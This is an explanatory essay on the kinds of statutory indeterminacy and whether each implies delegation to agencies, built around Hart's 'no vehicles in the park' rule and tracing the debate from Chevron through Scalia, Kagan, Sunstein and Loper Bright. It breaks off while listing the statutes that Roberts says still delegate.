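# Kinds of statutory indeterminacy and whether each implies delegation

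## Five ways a law can leave a question open

Statutory indeterminacy means that a law's text does not settle a question that someone applying the law has to answer. All legislation has some of it. In the United States, Congress leaves the running of many statutes to agencies, so agencies meet the unsettled questions first. This has led to a long dispute in administrative law (the law that governs government agencies) over who gets to answer them.

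A legislature writes the law. An agency carries it out by writing regulations, granting permits and imposing penalties, as the Environmental Protection Agency does with the Clean Air Act. A court becomes involved when somebody who objects to the agency's reading of the law sues.

A gap is any point that a law does not settle. Government lawyers have often defended an agency's reading of a law by arguing that because the law leaves a gap, the legislature must have meant the agency to fill it. That conclusion is a claim of implied delegation. A delegation is a grant of authority to decide a question within limits, so that others, including judges, must accept any reasonable decision. It is implied when no clause states it and a court infers it from the law's wording, structure or silence. After the Supreme Court decided *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in 1984, federal courts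 came to draw that inference more or less by default. The Court ended this practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, but left room for the inference in particular cases.

A law can leave a question open in five ways, and inferring delegation can look reasonable for one and not for another. Legislators may choose unclear wording because they cannot agree on anything clearer. They may write an ambiguous sentence without noticing, choose a vague term, or leave a matter out. Or the law may work well until a situation arises that its drafters did not foresee.

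### The park

The best-known example comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers an automobile, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, some standard instance about which nobody has doubts. Around the core lies a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Deduction does not decide those cases, and Hart wrote that someone "must take the responsibility of deciding" them.

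Hart was thinking mainly of judges. But suppose a town council adopted his rule in 1958 and gave a parks department the job of enforcing it. The department puts up signs, turns people back at the gate and fines those who get past. Hart's "someone" could then be either a judge or the department. Suppose also that the council added a few clauses to the rule, some of them badly written.

The bicycle is a case of vagueness. A vague term has one meaning but no sharp boundary. People roughly agree on what a vehicle is but not on how far the term extends. Hoopes (2018), in *Chevron's Pure Questions*, compares vague terms to color words. A ripe strawberry is red and a carrot is orange, but people will disagree about the shades in between. To decide about the bicycle, somebody has to pick out the features that make a car a vehicle and judge whether a bicycle has enough of them. Federal statutes contain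 many vague terms. In one case Hoopes discusses, the question was whether stormwater running off logging roads was "associated with industrial activity", and logging is like running a car factory in some ways but not in others.

Ambiguous words, by contrast, have two or more distinct meanings, only one of which can apply. When the meanings belong to a single word, linguists call the ambiguity lexical, and the stock example is "bank". Suppose one of the council's added clauses reads "delivery vans may stop at the bank", and the park has a river along its east side and a savings bank by its north gate. Thinking about the outer limits of the word won't help a van driver, who needs to know which bank the clause refers to. The same problem arises in real disputes. Garner's *Ambiguity in Law* describes a contract case about whether "chicken" meant only young broilers or also included old stewing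 hens.

An ambiguity is syntactic when every word is clear but the way the words fit together is not. Another of the council's clauses lets the department impound "motorized scooters and bicycles" left overnight. The clause covers an ordinary pedal bicycle only if "motorized" modifies "scooters" alone. According to Hoopes, the most common syntactic ambiguity in statutes is a modifier like this one, at one end of a list with no indication of how many items it modifies. Criminal laws that punish whoever "knowingly" does one of several things raise the same question.

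Roughly, a vague term leaves a range of possible answers, and one could draw the line almost anywhere along it (bicycles out, children's tricycles in, cargo bikes out), while an ambiguous term leaves a short list. Solum's *Interpretation-Construction Distinction* (2010) puts this difference first among the preliminaries to its theory of how legal texts work. Courts have been much less careful and tend to call every unclear text "ambiguous", which, as Hoopes points out, gives "ambiguous" itself two meanings. Garner lists five varieties of ambiguity, one of them illustrated by the contract for goods on the ship *Peerless* when two ships had that name, and adds that one provision can have several at once.

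A law is silent when it has no provision on the question asked. Suppose the department tows a car out of the park and bills the owner. The rule bans vehicles but does not mention the cost of removing them. It has no vague or ambiguous wording on whether the department may charge the owner, so a reader has to decide what, if anything, to conclude from the missing provision.

The other two kinds concern the people who wrote the rule. Compromise language is wording that its authors left unclear on purpose because they could not agree. If half the council wanted to ban bicycles from the park and half wanted to allow them, both halves could vote for the word "vehicle," each hoping that whoever applied the rule later would take its side. An unforeseen circumstance is a situation that the drafters did not have in view, such as a delivery robot arriving at the gate of a park whose rule was written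 in 1958. Hart expected such cases, writing that human invention keeps producing variants on the familiar.

Some doubts about the park do not fit neatly into any of these kinds. Lon Fuller, who answered Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*, asked about a working military truck from the Second World War, set on a pedestal as a memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park*, the truck plainly counts as a vehicle in ordinary talk, so Hoopes understates the problem by treating it as one more borderline vehicle. Fuller's point was that we still cannot know whether the rule covers the truck until we ask what the rule is for. If he was right, a law can leave a question open even where its words look perfectly clear. Ordinary readers seem to partly agree with him. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* reports a study in which people saw pairs of possible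 vehicles and were asked which was the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, or the bigger nuisance in a park. The judgments about violations followed both the meaning of the words and the intention behind the rule. A judge could accept this evidence about how people read signs and still think that courts should stick to the words.

Defining a term does not always help either. In *The "No Vehicles in the Park" riddle solved by the U.S. Code*, Blackman (2010) found a federal definition of "vehicle" that includes every artificial contrivance that people use, or could use, for transportation on land. The definition covers skateboards, but Blackman says it also covers baby carriages and wheelchairs, so a town that adopted it would have a ban that no reasonable council would want. It also leaves airplanes in doubt, since they travel on land only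 on their way to and from the air.

### Form and cause

These kinds are useful as a list but make a poor classification, because they answer two different questions. Ambiguity, vagueness and silence describe the form of the text, while compromise, accident and lack of foresight describe how it came to have that form. The council's slip over the bank belongs under both headings, since its form is ambiguity and its cause is accident. Accident and lack of foresight are easy to confuse. The cause is accident if a careful colleague rereading the draft on the day of the vote would have spotted the problem, and lack of foresight if there was nothing yet to spot.

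Any gap has both a form and a cause, and the two combine freely, as the park shows.

| | Compromise | Accident | Lack of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguity** | Members split over impounding pedal bicycles adopt "motorized scooters and bicycles", which each side can read its own way | Vans may stop "at the bank", and nobody notices that the park has a river bank and a savings bank | Vans may stop "at the bank" when the river has the only one; a savings bank opens by the gate twenty years later |
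| **Vagueness** | Members who want bicycles out and members who want them in all vote for "vehicle" | The council means "motor vehicle", the clerk copies "vehicle", and bicycles become doubtful | The council writes "vehicle" with cars in mind, and a delivery robot arrives |
| **Silence** | Members cannot agree on who pays for towing and drop the clause | The council agrees that the owner pays, and the clerk leaves the clause out of the final copy | The rule has no provision on cameras that read license plates at the gate |

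The two cells about the bank contain the same words. A judge who had only the text could see that "bank" has two meanings, but could not tell whether the council had been careless or merely unlucky. A reader can generally see the form of a gap in the text, but has to look for its cause in minutes, earlier drafts and people's memories. The members of a council, let alone the 535 members of Congress, may also each have had a different reason for voting as they did.

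The council may also have written "vehicle" because it wanted the parks department to work out the details, a possible cause that the table omits. The Chevron Court listed this as one explanation for the gap before it, along with the possibilities that Congress had not considered the question at that level of detail and that neither side could build a coalition. It said that which explanation was true did not matter for a court's purposes. The Loper Bright Court disagreed. In its view, many or perhaps most ambiguities may be unintentional, and Congress's failure to agree on a question or to consider it does not necessarily show that it wanted the agency to decide. The table leaves out the wish to delegate because the dispute is over whether any of the nine cells gives good reason to believe that such a wish existed.

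### What delegation adds

*The Gray Area* (Stephenson, 2026) describes two things a person may be doing when she picks one of several reasonable readings of a law and gives it legal force. She may be interpreting the law, which has a correct meaning that is hard to find, and finding it is a judge's job. Or she may be making policy, because nothing in the law requires one choice over the others, and choosing among permitted options is ordinarily work for the executive branch. Much of the argument over implied delegation is about which description fits which gap.

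Suppose the department announces that bicycles are vehicles and fines a cyclist, who sues. If the council delegated nothing, the judge reads the rule for herself and looks for its best reading, the single meaning a court reaches after using all its interpretive tools. She may well consider the department's view, since it has dealt with bicycles for years. But if she concludes that "vehicle" does not include bicycles, the cyclist gets his money back, even if the department's view was sensible.

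If the council did delegate, the judge has less to decide. She checks whether the council gave this decision to the department, where the department's authority ends, and whether the department reached its result through reasoning. Loper Bright leaves these tasks to a court that has found a delegation. Within the limits of its authority the department wins, whether it bans bicycles or allows them. It would lose if it tried to fine someone for bringing a dog, because that is outside those limits.

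A delegated answer can also change. A new parks commissioner might readmit bicycles next spring, and both policies would have been lawful while in force. The Chevron Court accepted this for agencies, saying that an agency's first interpretation was not "instantly carved in stone". A statute's best reading, by contrast, is not supposed to change, because under Loper Bright the statute's meaning is fixed at enactment.

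Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, whose figures Hoopes reports, found that agencies won 77.4 percent of the cases in which federal appeals courts applied Chevron deference, and 38.5 percent of those in which the courts considered the question afresh. The gap overstates the effect of the doctrine, probably by a good deal, because judges decided which cases got deference and the two sets of cases surely differed. Still, deference very likely accounts for some of the gap.

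Lawyers have used "deference" both for accepting an agency's answer and for only considering it respectfully, and Stephenson rightly complains that these are different things. The Loper Bright opinion mostly uses "deference" for the first and "respect" or "weight" for the second. Here too, "deference" means that a court accepts an agency's reasonable reading even where the court would have chosen another.

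Congress sometimes delegates expressly, as it did when it exempted certain companionship services for the elderly from federal labor standards and left the Secretary of Labor to define the terms. The council could have done the same with "vehicle, as the parks department defines it". Congress can also instruct courts to resolve an issue without deference; Stephenson gives a provision of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act as a rare example. Words like "appropriate" and "reasonable" fall between these two, and the Loper Bright Court accepted that they leave an agency some flexibility.

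Most unclear provisions come with no such help. Justice Antonin Scalia, an early champion of Chevron, thought that in the vast majority of cases Congress had not considered who should decide. A court therefore needs a rule about what to presume, and there are three main positions on what it should be.

The first view is that every gap in a statute that an agency administers delegates the question to that agency, whatever the gap's form or cause. The second is that no gap delegates anything by itself, so a court must find the best reading of the statute, and the agency has discretion only if the best reading is that the legislature granted it. The third is that only some gaps delegate. Hoopes defends a version in which delegation depends on the form of the gap, so the parks department would decide about the bicycle and the judge would decide about the bank.

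## The view that every kind of gap delegates

The view that every gap delegates grew out of a dispute about factory permits. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to deal with states that had missed the national air quality standards. A company in one of those states needed a permit to build or modify a "major stationary source" of air pollution, and the permit imposed strict conditions, including the lowest achievable rate of emissions. "Major" meant emitting at least 100 tons a year. Congress did not make clear whether the "source" was the whole factory or each polluting machine inside it.

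The answer mattered most to companies with old equipment. Suppose a steelworks replaced a furnace that emitted 300 tons a year with one that emitted 200. If each furnace was a source, the company needed a permit for the new one, but if the whole steelworks was the source, it needed no permit because its emissions had gone down. Regulators called the plant-wide approach the "bubble" because they measured the plant's emissions as if it sat under a dome with a single opening.

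In August 1980, relying heavily on two appeals court rulings, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required a permit whenever a plant or one of its parts significantly increased its emissions. A new administration took office in 1981 and began a review of regulatory burdens, and by October the agency was letting states use the bubble. It argued that the 1980 rule discouraged companies from replacing dirty old equipment. The Natural Resources Defense Council and two other groups sued. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them, although it admitted that Congress had not explicitly defined the term for this program and that the legislative history was "at best contradictory". The court based its decision on the program's purpose, considering the bubble mandatory in programs for keeping clean air clean and "inappropriate" in programs for improving dirty air.

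In the Supreme Court's *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1984), all six justices who decided the case sided with the EPA. Justice John Paul Stevens found that neither the text nor its history settled whether a single building within a plant must count as a source. The challengers argued that it must, citing a definition elsewhere in the Act, "any building, structure, facility, or installation". Stevens thought that the four words overlapped too much to settle the matter. If they showed any intention, he wrote, it was to widen the agency's power. He held that the appeals court had erred by imposing its own fixed definition after concluding that Congress had not chosen one.

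Stevens set out two steps for such cases. A court first uses the ordinary tools of interpretation to ask whether Congress has directly addressed the precise question. If it has, its answer binds the agency and the court. If the statute is "silent or ambiguous" on the point, the court defers to any permissible reading the agency has adopted.

Congress had wanted both cleaner air and economic growth, but had not struck the balance between them in enough detail to settle the dispute. Stevens wrote that Congress may have wished to delegate the question, overlooked it, or deadlocked over it (page 865 of the official report). In a deadlock, he supposed, those on each side had "decided to take their chances with the scheme devised by the agency". For a court's purposes, he wrote, "it matters not" which of these had happened.

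The words "silent or ambiguous" cover every form of gap, at least as courts use "ambiguous", and under page 865 the cause of the gap is irrelevant. A judge who applied *Chevron* to the park example would therefore treat every cell of the table alike, whether the council had been careless, unlucky or deadlocked. The parks department would decide about the bicycle and the bank, so long as its answers were reasonable.

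Stevens had two reasons for thinking that the cause of a gap did not matter. Judges are not experts in air pollution, and they do not answer to voters, whereas an agency answers to a president who does and may properly rely on that president's views of wise policy. He suspected the environmental groups of refighting in court a battle they had lost in the agency and in the 32 jurisdictions that had chosen the bubble. But Sunstein (2006) points out in *Beyond Marbury* that these are practical arguments, and that the Court had no evidence that Congress had delegated this question to the EPA. Stevens had written earlier in the opinion that a delegation is sometimes implicit, but he did not explain how a court could infer one without considering what Congress had in mind.

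### Scalia's background rule

Justice Scalia, who joined the Court two years after the ruling, offered an explanation in a 1989 lecture at Duke University's law school. His premise was that courts owe deference only because, and only as far as, Congress has given an agency the power to make law. When a statute is unclear, Congress may have meant one particular result and expressed it badly, which leaves an ordinary question of law that a judge should answer. Or Congress may have had no particular result in mind and meant the agency to choose, in which case a judge should check only that the choice was reasonable.

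Before *Chevron*, courts used whatever clues seemed relevant to decide, one statute at a time, whether Congress had meant a single result or had meant to give the agency discretion. Scalia thought that Congress had usually meant neither, because it had seldom considered the matter.

If Scalia was right, a court cannot follow Congress's actual intention and has to presume one. He admitted that any intention it presumes is largely a fiction. But with a fixed presumption, members of Congress know in advance what will happen if they leave a point unclear, and can write something different into the statute if they dislike it. They have no such warning when courts search each statute for clues.

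The Court adopted a presumption of this sort in *Smiley v. Citibank* (1996), a dispute over whether late fees on credit cards counted as "interest". Scalia wrote for the Court that when Congress leaves ambiguity in a statute that an agency is to implement, courts presume Congress understood that the agency would resolve the ambiguity first, and wanted the agency, rather than the courts, to have whatever discretion the ambiguity allowed. This is an odd claim from Scalia, who believed that Congress had usually not thought about the matter, and it makes sense only as a statement of what courts will assume.

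In 2001 the Court partly retreated. *United States v. Mead* limited deference to cases where Congress appeared to have authorized an agency to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that authority. Scalia (2014), in *Remarks by the Honorable Antonin Scalia for the 25th Anniversary of Chevron*, a talk he gave in 2009, described the confusion that followed. Three appeals courts had considered informal policy statements from the federal housing department and weighed largely the same factors, but two deferred and one refused. Other courts had begun to avoid the question by announcing that the agency would win under any standard. Lawyers usually accept some confusion from a flexible test because they expect it to be more accurate. Scalia thought that this test was no more accurate, since there was no real congressional intention for a court to find, and so "we might as well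 have a clear answer".

The housing cases suggest that judges handle open-ended lists of factors badly. They are weaker evidence about kinds of gap, because those courts were disagreeing about how formal an agency's procedure had to be. Clarity alone does not support Scalia's conclusion, because a rule that judges always decide would be just as clear, and Congress could legislate around it just as easily.

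He therefore needed a reason to favor agencies. In 1989 he said that *Chevron* "more accurately reflects the reality of government". Statutes leave many choices open, and the country elects a president every four years partly to make those choices. An agency that keeps its discretion can change its policy after an election, as the EPA did over the bubble.

### What Congress would want

Justice Elena Kagan made the fullest case for agencies in her dissent from the Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright*. She wrote that Congress leaves some gaps intentionally, because it wants the agency to fill in part of the scheme or because it cannot agree. Others are "predictable accidents", which happen because drafters are sloppy, language has limits, or a subject is too specialized and varied for anyone to capture every detail. A provision may also raise a problem decades later that the Congress that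 passed it could not have anticipated. Kagan applied the same test to all of these gaps.

Stevens set aside the question of what Congress wanted, but Kagan answered it in general terms. She reasoned that members of Congress know nearly everything they write will contain some such flaw, even if they cannot tell where, so a court can ask whom they would want to deal with the flaws. She concluded that they would usually want the agency they had put in charge of the program, for three reasons.

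The first is expertise. Under the Endangered Species Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service protects "distinct population segments" of a species. The western gray squirrels in Washington State live apart from the rest of their species but differ little from it genetically. Whether that makes them distinct depends on how much and what kind of variation should count, which a biologist can judge better than a court can. Kagan made the same point using a dispute over the word "protein."

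Agencies also know from experience how a program works. The wildlife service had already applied the word "distinct" to the arctic grayling, a fish, and to desert eagles before courts reviewed those decisions, and it learned something from each case that helped with the next. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, adjusts payments to hospitals for differences in wages across "geographic areas", which could be cities, counties or metropolitan regions. The health department can calculate what hospitals would receive under each definition, ask the hospitals about it, and see how regulators have handled similar problems, while a court can do very little of this.

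Kagan's last reason was accountability. She thought that officials who answer to an elected president should make choices such as how to trade growth against clean air, or how much aircraft noise is compatible with the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon.

The presumption had limits even before 2024. An agency got no deference on a statute it did not administer, when it had skipped the proper procedures, or, in extraordinary cases, on questions of vast economic and political significance. Kagan saw these limits as part of the theory, since in such cases Congress would have no reason to prefer the agency. The limits concern the agency's role or the stakes, and they apply whether a gap is vague or ambiguous, deliberate or accidental.

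Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, objected that an ambiguity does not necessarily mean Congress wanted the agency to decide. Kagan agreed but thought the objection irrelevant, because a default rule is only a best guess about what Congress would generally want. Courts use many similar default rules, such as the presumptions that a statute applies only inside the United States and does not apply to past events unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Probably few members of Congress think about foreign conduct when they vote on a typical bill, yet the first presumption works tolerably well, and Congress can override it with a sentence.

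### Expecting gaps and choosing who fills them

Kagan's argument is weakest where it infers what Congress would want from what Congress knows. Two companies that sign a twenty-year supply contract know that it will not cover everything, but no one would conclude that they have let the supplier decide whatever it leaves out. Similarly, the members of the park's council may know that they draft badly, but they could still be surprised to learn that every drafting mistake had given the parks department new powers.

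Her defenders can reply that Congress, besides expecting gaps, has picked an agency, paid for its staff and authorized it to write rules for the program, and that the two companies have done nothing comparable. This is a good reply, but it means that the delegation comes from the grant of rulemaking power, and the gap is only a place where the agency might use that power. It also leaves open how far the grant extends. A council that lets its parks department make rules "to carry out this ordinance" might have been thinking of opening hours and gate passes, not the meaning of "vehicle".

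Kagan also offered evidence that Congress was content with *Chevron*. Over forty years Congress passed or renewed hundreds of statutes, whose drafters knew about the doctrine, and she could find only two provisions that opted out of it. (The Gramm-Leach-Bliley provision that Stephenson mentions would make a third.) Bills to abolish the doctrine had failed. This is some evidence of approval, since opting out takes only a sentence and Congress has shown that it can write one, but it is weak. Most bills fail whatever their merits, and a president has strong reason to veto one that weakens the executive branch. The argument is also somewhat circular, because it relies on Congress's silence when the dispute is over how much a court may read into that silence.

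A better test is whether her reasons apply equally to every kind of gap. They apply well whatever the gap's cause. The biological question about the squirrels is the same whether Congress left "distinct" undefined in haste or on purpose. Her reasons apply less well to some forms of gap. Neither knowledge of bicycles nor years of running a park would help anyone tell which "bank" the council's clause refers to or whether "motorized" modifies "bicycles". Roberts complained that *Chevron* called for deference even in cases that had little to do with an agency's technical expertise.

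Kagan could answer that her rule only has to be right more often than the alternative. Whether that is enough depends on how well courts can tell vague terms from ambiguities. Suppose, for illustration, that two thirds of gaps are vague terms and one third are ambiguities, and that Congress, if asked, would choose the agency for 90 percent of the vague terms but only 30 percent of the ambiguities. A rule that the agency always decides would then match Congress's wishes in 70 percent of cases, and a rule that judges always decide would match them in 30 percent. A court that sent the vague terms to the agency and kept the ambiguities would match them in about 83 percent.

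That figure assumes that judges never confuse the two. If they put one gap in five in the wrong class, the sorting court's accuracy falls to 70 percent, the same as the uniform rule's, and the uniform rule is much easier to apply. So a guess that is best on average is a good reason to treat all gaps alike if the kinds differ little in what Congress would want, or if judges cannot reliably tell them apart. Otherwise, a court that uses one rule for all gaps ignores information it has.

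Evidence of whether Congress delegated might also lie outside the gap. In *Chevron's Mistake*, Bressman (2009) argued that courts had given too little weight to signs such as the complexity of an issue and the procedures Congress had set up for the agency. A court taking this approach would still infer delegations, but from how Congress designed the program.

### Sunstein's change of mind

Sunstein has argued on both sides of this question. In 1987 he complained that *Chevron* let administrators decide the scope of their own authority, and wrote that "foxes should not guard henhouses". In *Interpreting Statutes in the Regulatory State*, Sunstein (1989) objected that "[a]n ambiguity is simply not a delegation of law-interpreting power." An unclear provision raises a question about its meaning without showing who should answer it.

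By 2006 Sunstein was defending the doctrine, though he agreed with Scalia that the delegation was a fiction. He also added a historical reason for doubt. When Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies work, in 1946, agencies did most of their important business by judging individual cases. Sunstein thought that if Congress had wanted courts to defer to the countless interpretations that came out of those cases, somebody would almost certainly have mentioned it in the long debates over the bill. He still accepted the 1989 objection but no longer thought it decided the matter.

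Sunstein was persuaded by an idea from the legal realists, early twentieth-century scholars who held that judges facing a truly unclear statute rely on their own views of policy. He gave three examples, including a regulation on what it means to "harm" an endangered animal and the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco. In each, the statute seemed ambiguous and the judges split along political lines. Even Scalia, a defender of deference, voted against the agency in the endangered species case. Three cases that Sunstein chose himself cannot show how often this happens. But if policy views are going to settle a question anyway, it is hard to see why they should be the judge's and not the president's. Besides expertise and accountability, Sunstein argued that agencies can adapt an old statute to new facts and values more easily than courts can, and that deference saves time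 and keeps appeals courts in different regions from reading the same statute differently.

He acknowledged that expertise and accountability can conflict, as when a White House pressures an agency's scientists. He also acknowledged that deferring to an agency makes little sense if organized industries control it or it is biased in some other way. Several states had already taken different approaches. New York's courts varied their deference according to how much a question drew on an agency's special competence, and California's rejected the idea that agencies had received any authority to interpret statutes.

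These doubts have moved people both toward and away from *Chevron*. Sunstein's *Chevron As Law* (2019) recalls that conservatives first welcomed the decision because it took policy away from unelected judges who kept demanding more regulation, while its main critics, on the left, feared that it would shield agencies influenced by private interests. By 2019 the two sides had traded places. Sunstein opposed overruling *Chevron*, and he reprinted his old passage about the foxes in a footnote. He wrote that he had much disliked the passage fifteen years earlier and disliked it less now, "But I still dislike it." In *Loper Bright*, Roberts quoted Sunstein's 1989 article for the majority, and Kagan quoted the 2019 one in dissent.

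## The view that no gap delegates by itself

*Loper Bright* arose from a dispute over whether herring boats had to pay for the government observers they carried, but six justices held more generally that a judge cannot infer, merely because a statute is unclear, that Congress wanted the agency to settle the matter. Roberts, writing for the majority, adopted Sunstein's 1989 objection.

Roberts began with the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires a court reviewing an agency's action to "decide all relevant questions of law". The Act also requires courts to be deferential when they review an agency's policy choices and some of its findings of fact. Roberts thought that Congress would have included a similar requirement for questions of law if it had wanted deference there too. An agency can still have discretion, because the best reading of a statute may be that Congress granted it. But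 there must be some reason to read the statute that way, and Chevron's defenders had relied on a presumption instead.

Roberts wrote that presumptions have a place in reading statutes "only to the extent that they approximate reality." He cited the Chevron Court's admission that Congress may have deadlocked over a point or overlooked it. Council members who fail to agree about bicycles have not agreed on who should decide, and members who never thought about delivery robots had no view on who should deal with them. Roberts also suggested that most ambiguities may be accidents, but his only support was James Madison's remark that no language has words for every complex idea. That remark explains why accidental ambiguities occur, but it is not evidence of how common they are.

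The Court does not usually require its presumptions to match what Congress does. Gluck (2024), in *Overruling Chevron Without a Coherent Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, compares *Chevron* with the canons, the rules of thumb that judges use to read statutes. Courts often presume that Congress uses a word consistently across federal law. In Gluck and Bressman's survey of congressional drafters, only 9 percent said that drafters often or always intend this for statutes on unrelated subjects. Fewer than 15 percent used the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. If a presumption has to match what Congress does, much of the Court's ordinary method fails along with *Chevron*.

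The existence of other false presumptions does not justify *Chevron*'s. But Roberts needed a reason to single out this one, and his best reason was its conflict with the Administrative Procedure Act. His argument therefore depends more on the Act, and less on how Congress really behaves, than his talk of "reality" suggests.

### The same words without an agency

Many lawsuits over unclear statutes don't involve an agency. Suppose a cyclist knocks down a pedestrian in the park, and the pedestrian sues the cyclist without involving the parks department, arguing that the cyclist had no right to ride there because a bicycle is a vehicle. The judge can't say that the council left a gap and any reasonable reading will do, because the two sides have opposite readings and one of them has to lose. She has to decide what "vehicle" means. Roberts observed that in such a case the ambiguity "is not a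 delegation to anybody". The rule has the same wording when the department fines the cyclist, so the unclear word alone cannot give the department its power.

This is the best argument in the opinion. Anyone who thinks unclear wording alone implies delegation will find it very hard to answer, but it has less force against someone who relies on unclear wording together with something else. At the hearing, Chevron's defenders answered that agencies know more than courts, and the challengers replied that a judge can listen to an expert without obeying him. *The Chevron Argument* (Merrill, 2024), a post written the week after the hearing, suggests a better answer. Merrill, a Columbia law professor who has written a history of the doctrine, thought the defenders should have said that Congress can direct an agency to do the interpreting, whereas in a suit between two private people it has not given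 anyone that job.

Roberts wrote later in the opinion that a statute's meaning does not change when an agency "happens to be involved". But an agency is involved because Congress put it in charge of the statute. A judge can learn something about Congress's wishes from that choice that she could not learn in the pedestrian's case, though she cannot learn from it how far the agency's authority extends.

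Merrill's approach would also have stopped judges from deferring on the basis of one unclear word. They would have had to look for signs of delegation in the rest of the statute and sometimes in later statutes, as the Court did in 2000 when it decided whether the Food and Drug Administration could regulate tobacco. Merrill and Roberts therefore largely agree that unclear wording is the wrong thing to look for. So do some people who generally favor strong agencies. Richard Revesz and Max Sarinsky, writing on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, called it a "commonsense notion" that not every ambiguity is an intentional delegation.

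### One best meaning

Roberts went further than rejecting Chevron's presumption required, claiming that statutes, "no matter how impenetrable", must have a single best meaning, which Congress fixes when it enacts them. If that is right, a court never has several permissible readings for an agency to choose among, because every reading except the best one is wrong.

Kagan thought this misdescribed what Congress does. She gave five examples of typical disputes, including those over the squirrels and the quiet of the Grand Canyon, and wrote that Congress had not "in any real-world sense" fixed the answer in any of them. In her view, a court might use every tool it had and still find that Congress's instructions had "run out".

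Neomi Rao, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, has given the best defense of the majority on this point. In her lecture *Best Meaning Interpretation* (Rao 2025), she distinguishes hard questions from questions that have no answer. Her example is *Fischer v. United States*, in which prosecutors used a law against obstructing an official proceeding to charge people who forced their way into the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought the plain words of the clause they used covered the rioters. The *Fischer* majority read the clause more narrowly because it follows one about destroying documents. Rao prefers the majority's reading, but she does not take Barrett's dissent as a sign that neither side was right. She also cites the legal scholar Gary Lawson, who argued that indeterminacy all but disappears if one asks only for the best available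 answer, however uncertain.

Lawson's point eliminates many supposed gaps. A judge who is only 55 percent confident that "vehicle" excludes bicycles still has a best reading. The point works especially well for ambiguity, where she has a short list of readings to rank. Delivery vans are more likely to go to a savings bank than a river bank, so the council's clause about the "bank" probably has a best reading even though the council was careless. But Roberts made a much stronger claim than that judges can rank the readings. He claimed that the legislature had fixed one of them. Gluck sees a further tension between that claim and the present justices' usual method, which is to ask how an ordinary person would understand a statute's words. Ordinary people read old statutes with today's understanding, not that of the year of enactment.

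Compromise language seems at first to be a counterexample to this view. If half the council wanted bicycles banned and half wanted them allowed, there was no shared intention about bicycles for a judge to discover. A textualist judge would reply that she is looking for the meaning of the words, not for an intention. The rule might send all vehicles to the car park or set fines by engine size, and either would suggest that it excludes bicycles, even if the council was deadlocked. A rule can also answer a question that nobody thought of, since one from 1958 plainly covers a car designed last year. Compromise is still the harder case, because people who have agreed to disagree have a motive to take the clues out of the draft.

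The claim is weakest on questions of degree. Congress ordered a "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon, and officials had to decide how much of the park should be quiet and for how many hours a day. Nobody could seriously maintain that the best meaning of "substantial" is half the park for three quarters of the day rather than 45 percent of it for two thirds. Roberts could sensibly reply, and may well do so, that on the best reading Congress left the numbers to the agency. But a judge who reasons this way treats the gap as evidence, inferring delegation partly from the fact that the words do not supply an answer.

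Ties raise a smaller problem. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, had written in 2019 that the law never runs out, but also that in rare cases it has several equally correct meanings. Rao quotes the passage with approval, though it does not fit well with Roberts's "must". The blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026) asks what a court should do when the agency's reading and its opponent's are equally good. Its author had asked several panels on *Loper Bright* without getting an answer, then found one in the work of a writer named Zaic, who would let the agency's reading stand. That would preserve some of *Chevron*, though probably very little, because judges seldom admit to a tie.

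Roberts made a good point that Kagan gave no rule for when a judge who has not found the best reading should stop looking and declare the statute ambiguous. A judge who must keep looking avoids that decision, but the further she goes past the real clues, the more her answer will reflect her own preferences. Coglianese and Froomkin (2025), in *Loper Bright's Disingenuity*, warn that when judges replace an agency's view of what is best with their own, arguments about meaning easily turn into choices about policy.

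Rao worries about the opposite danger, that if statutes often lacked a best meaning, people with claims against the government would have less law to rely on. This is a reason to hope that statutes have best meanings, but it isn't evidence that they do. It does favor having judges decide doubtful questions, since the agency is a party to the dispute.

### Courts as the default

Roberts replied to Kagan's point about expertise that courts handle technical questions all the time. The parties and the outsiders who file briefs know the subject, and a court can give weight to an agency's experience without having to follow it. In the squirrel case, a court would read the wildlife service's explanation and then decide. The government had also argued that deference keeps the law uniform across the country. Roberts answered that a uniform reading has little value if it is wrong. On accountability,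 he agreed that Congress leaves policy to political officials but denied that clearing up an ambiguity is policymaking.

The reply about expertise is correct but incomplete. A judge can learn from biologists how much two groups of squirrels differ without giving up the decision, but they cannot tell her how much difference should count. She can find the answer if the statute has a best meaning on that point. Otherwise she is making policy, even if she calls it interpretation. The reply about accountability therefore depends on the claim that every statute has a single best meaning.

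Roberts concluded that the "better presumption" is that Congress expects courts to do their ordinary job of interpreting statutes, with respect for the executive's views. The evidence he offered against *Chevron*'s presumption does not support his own, because a Congress that never considered a question was not thinking of judges any more than of agencies. The choice between the two presumptions again depends on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Merrill's *The Demise of Deference* (2024), a comment on the ruling, concludes that the majority failed to show that *Chevron* violated the Act.

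Merrill's reason, which he gave in January and credited to Henry Monaghan, another Columbia professor, was that a judge uses her independent judgment on a question of law when she works out for herself that Congress gave the question to an agency and therefore accepts the agency's answer. Roberts accepted this too and also cited Monaghan. The two sides therefore agree that a court must decide for itself whether Congress delegated, but they disagree about what should persuade it.

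### What still counts as a delegation

Roberts identified three kinds of statute that give an agency discretion. The first kind expressly lets an agency define a term. Besides the companionship clause, he cited a law that requires nuclear operators to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it. The second empowers an agency to make rules that "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme, a phrase from an 1825 case. The third tells an agency to regulate within the limits of a flexible term such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

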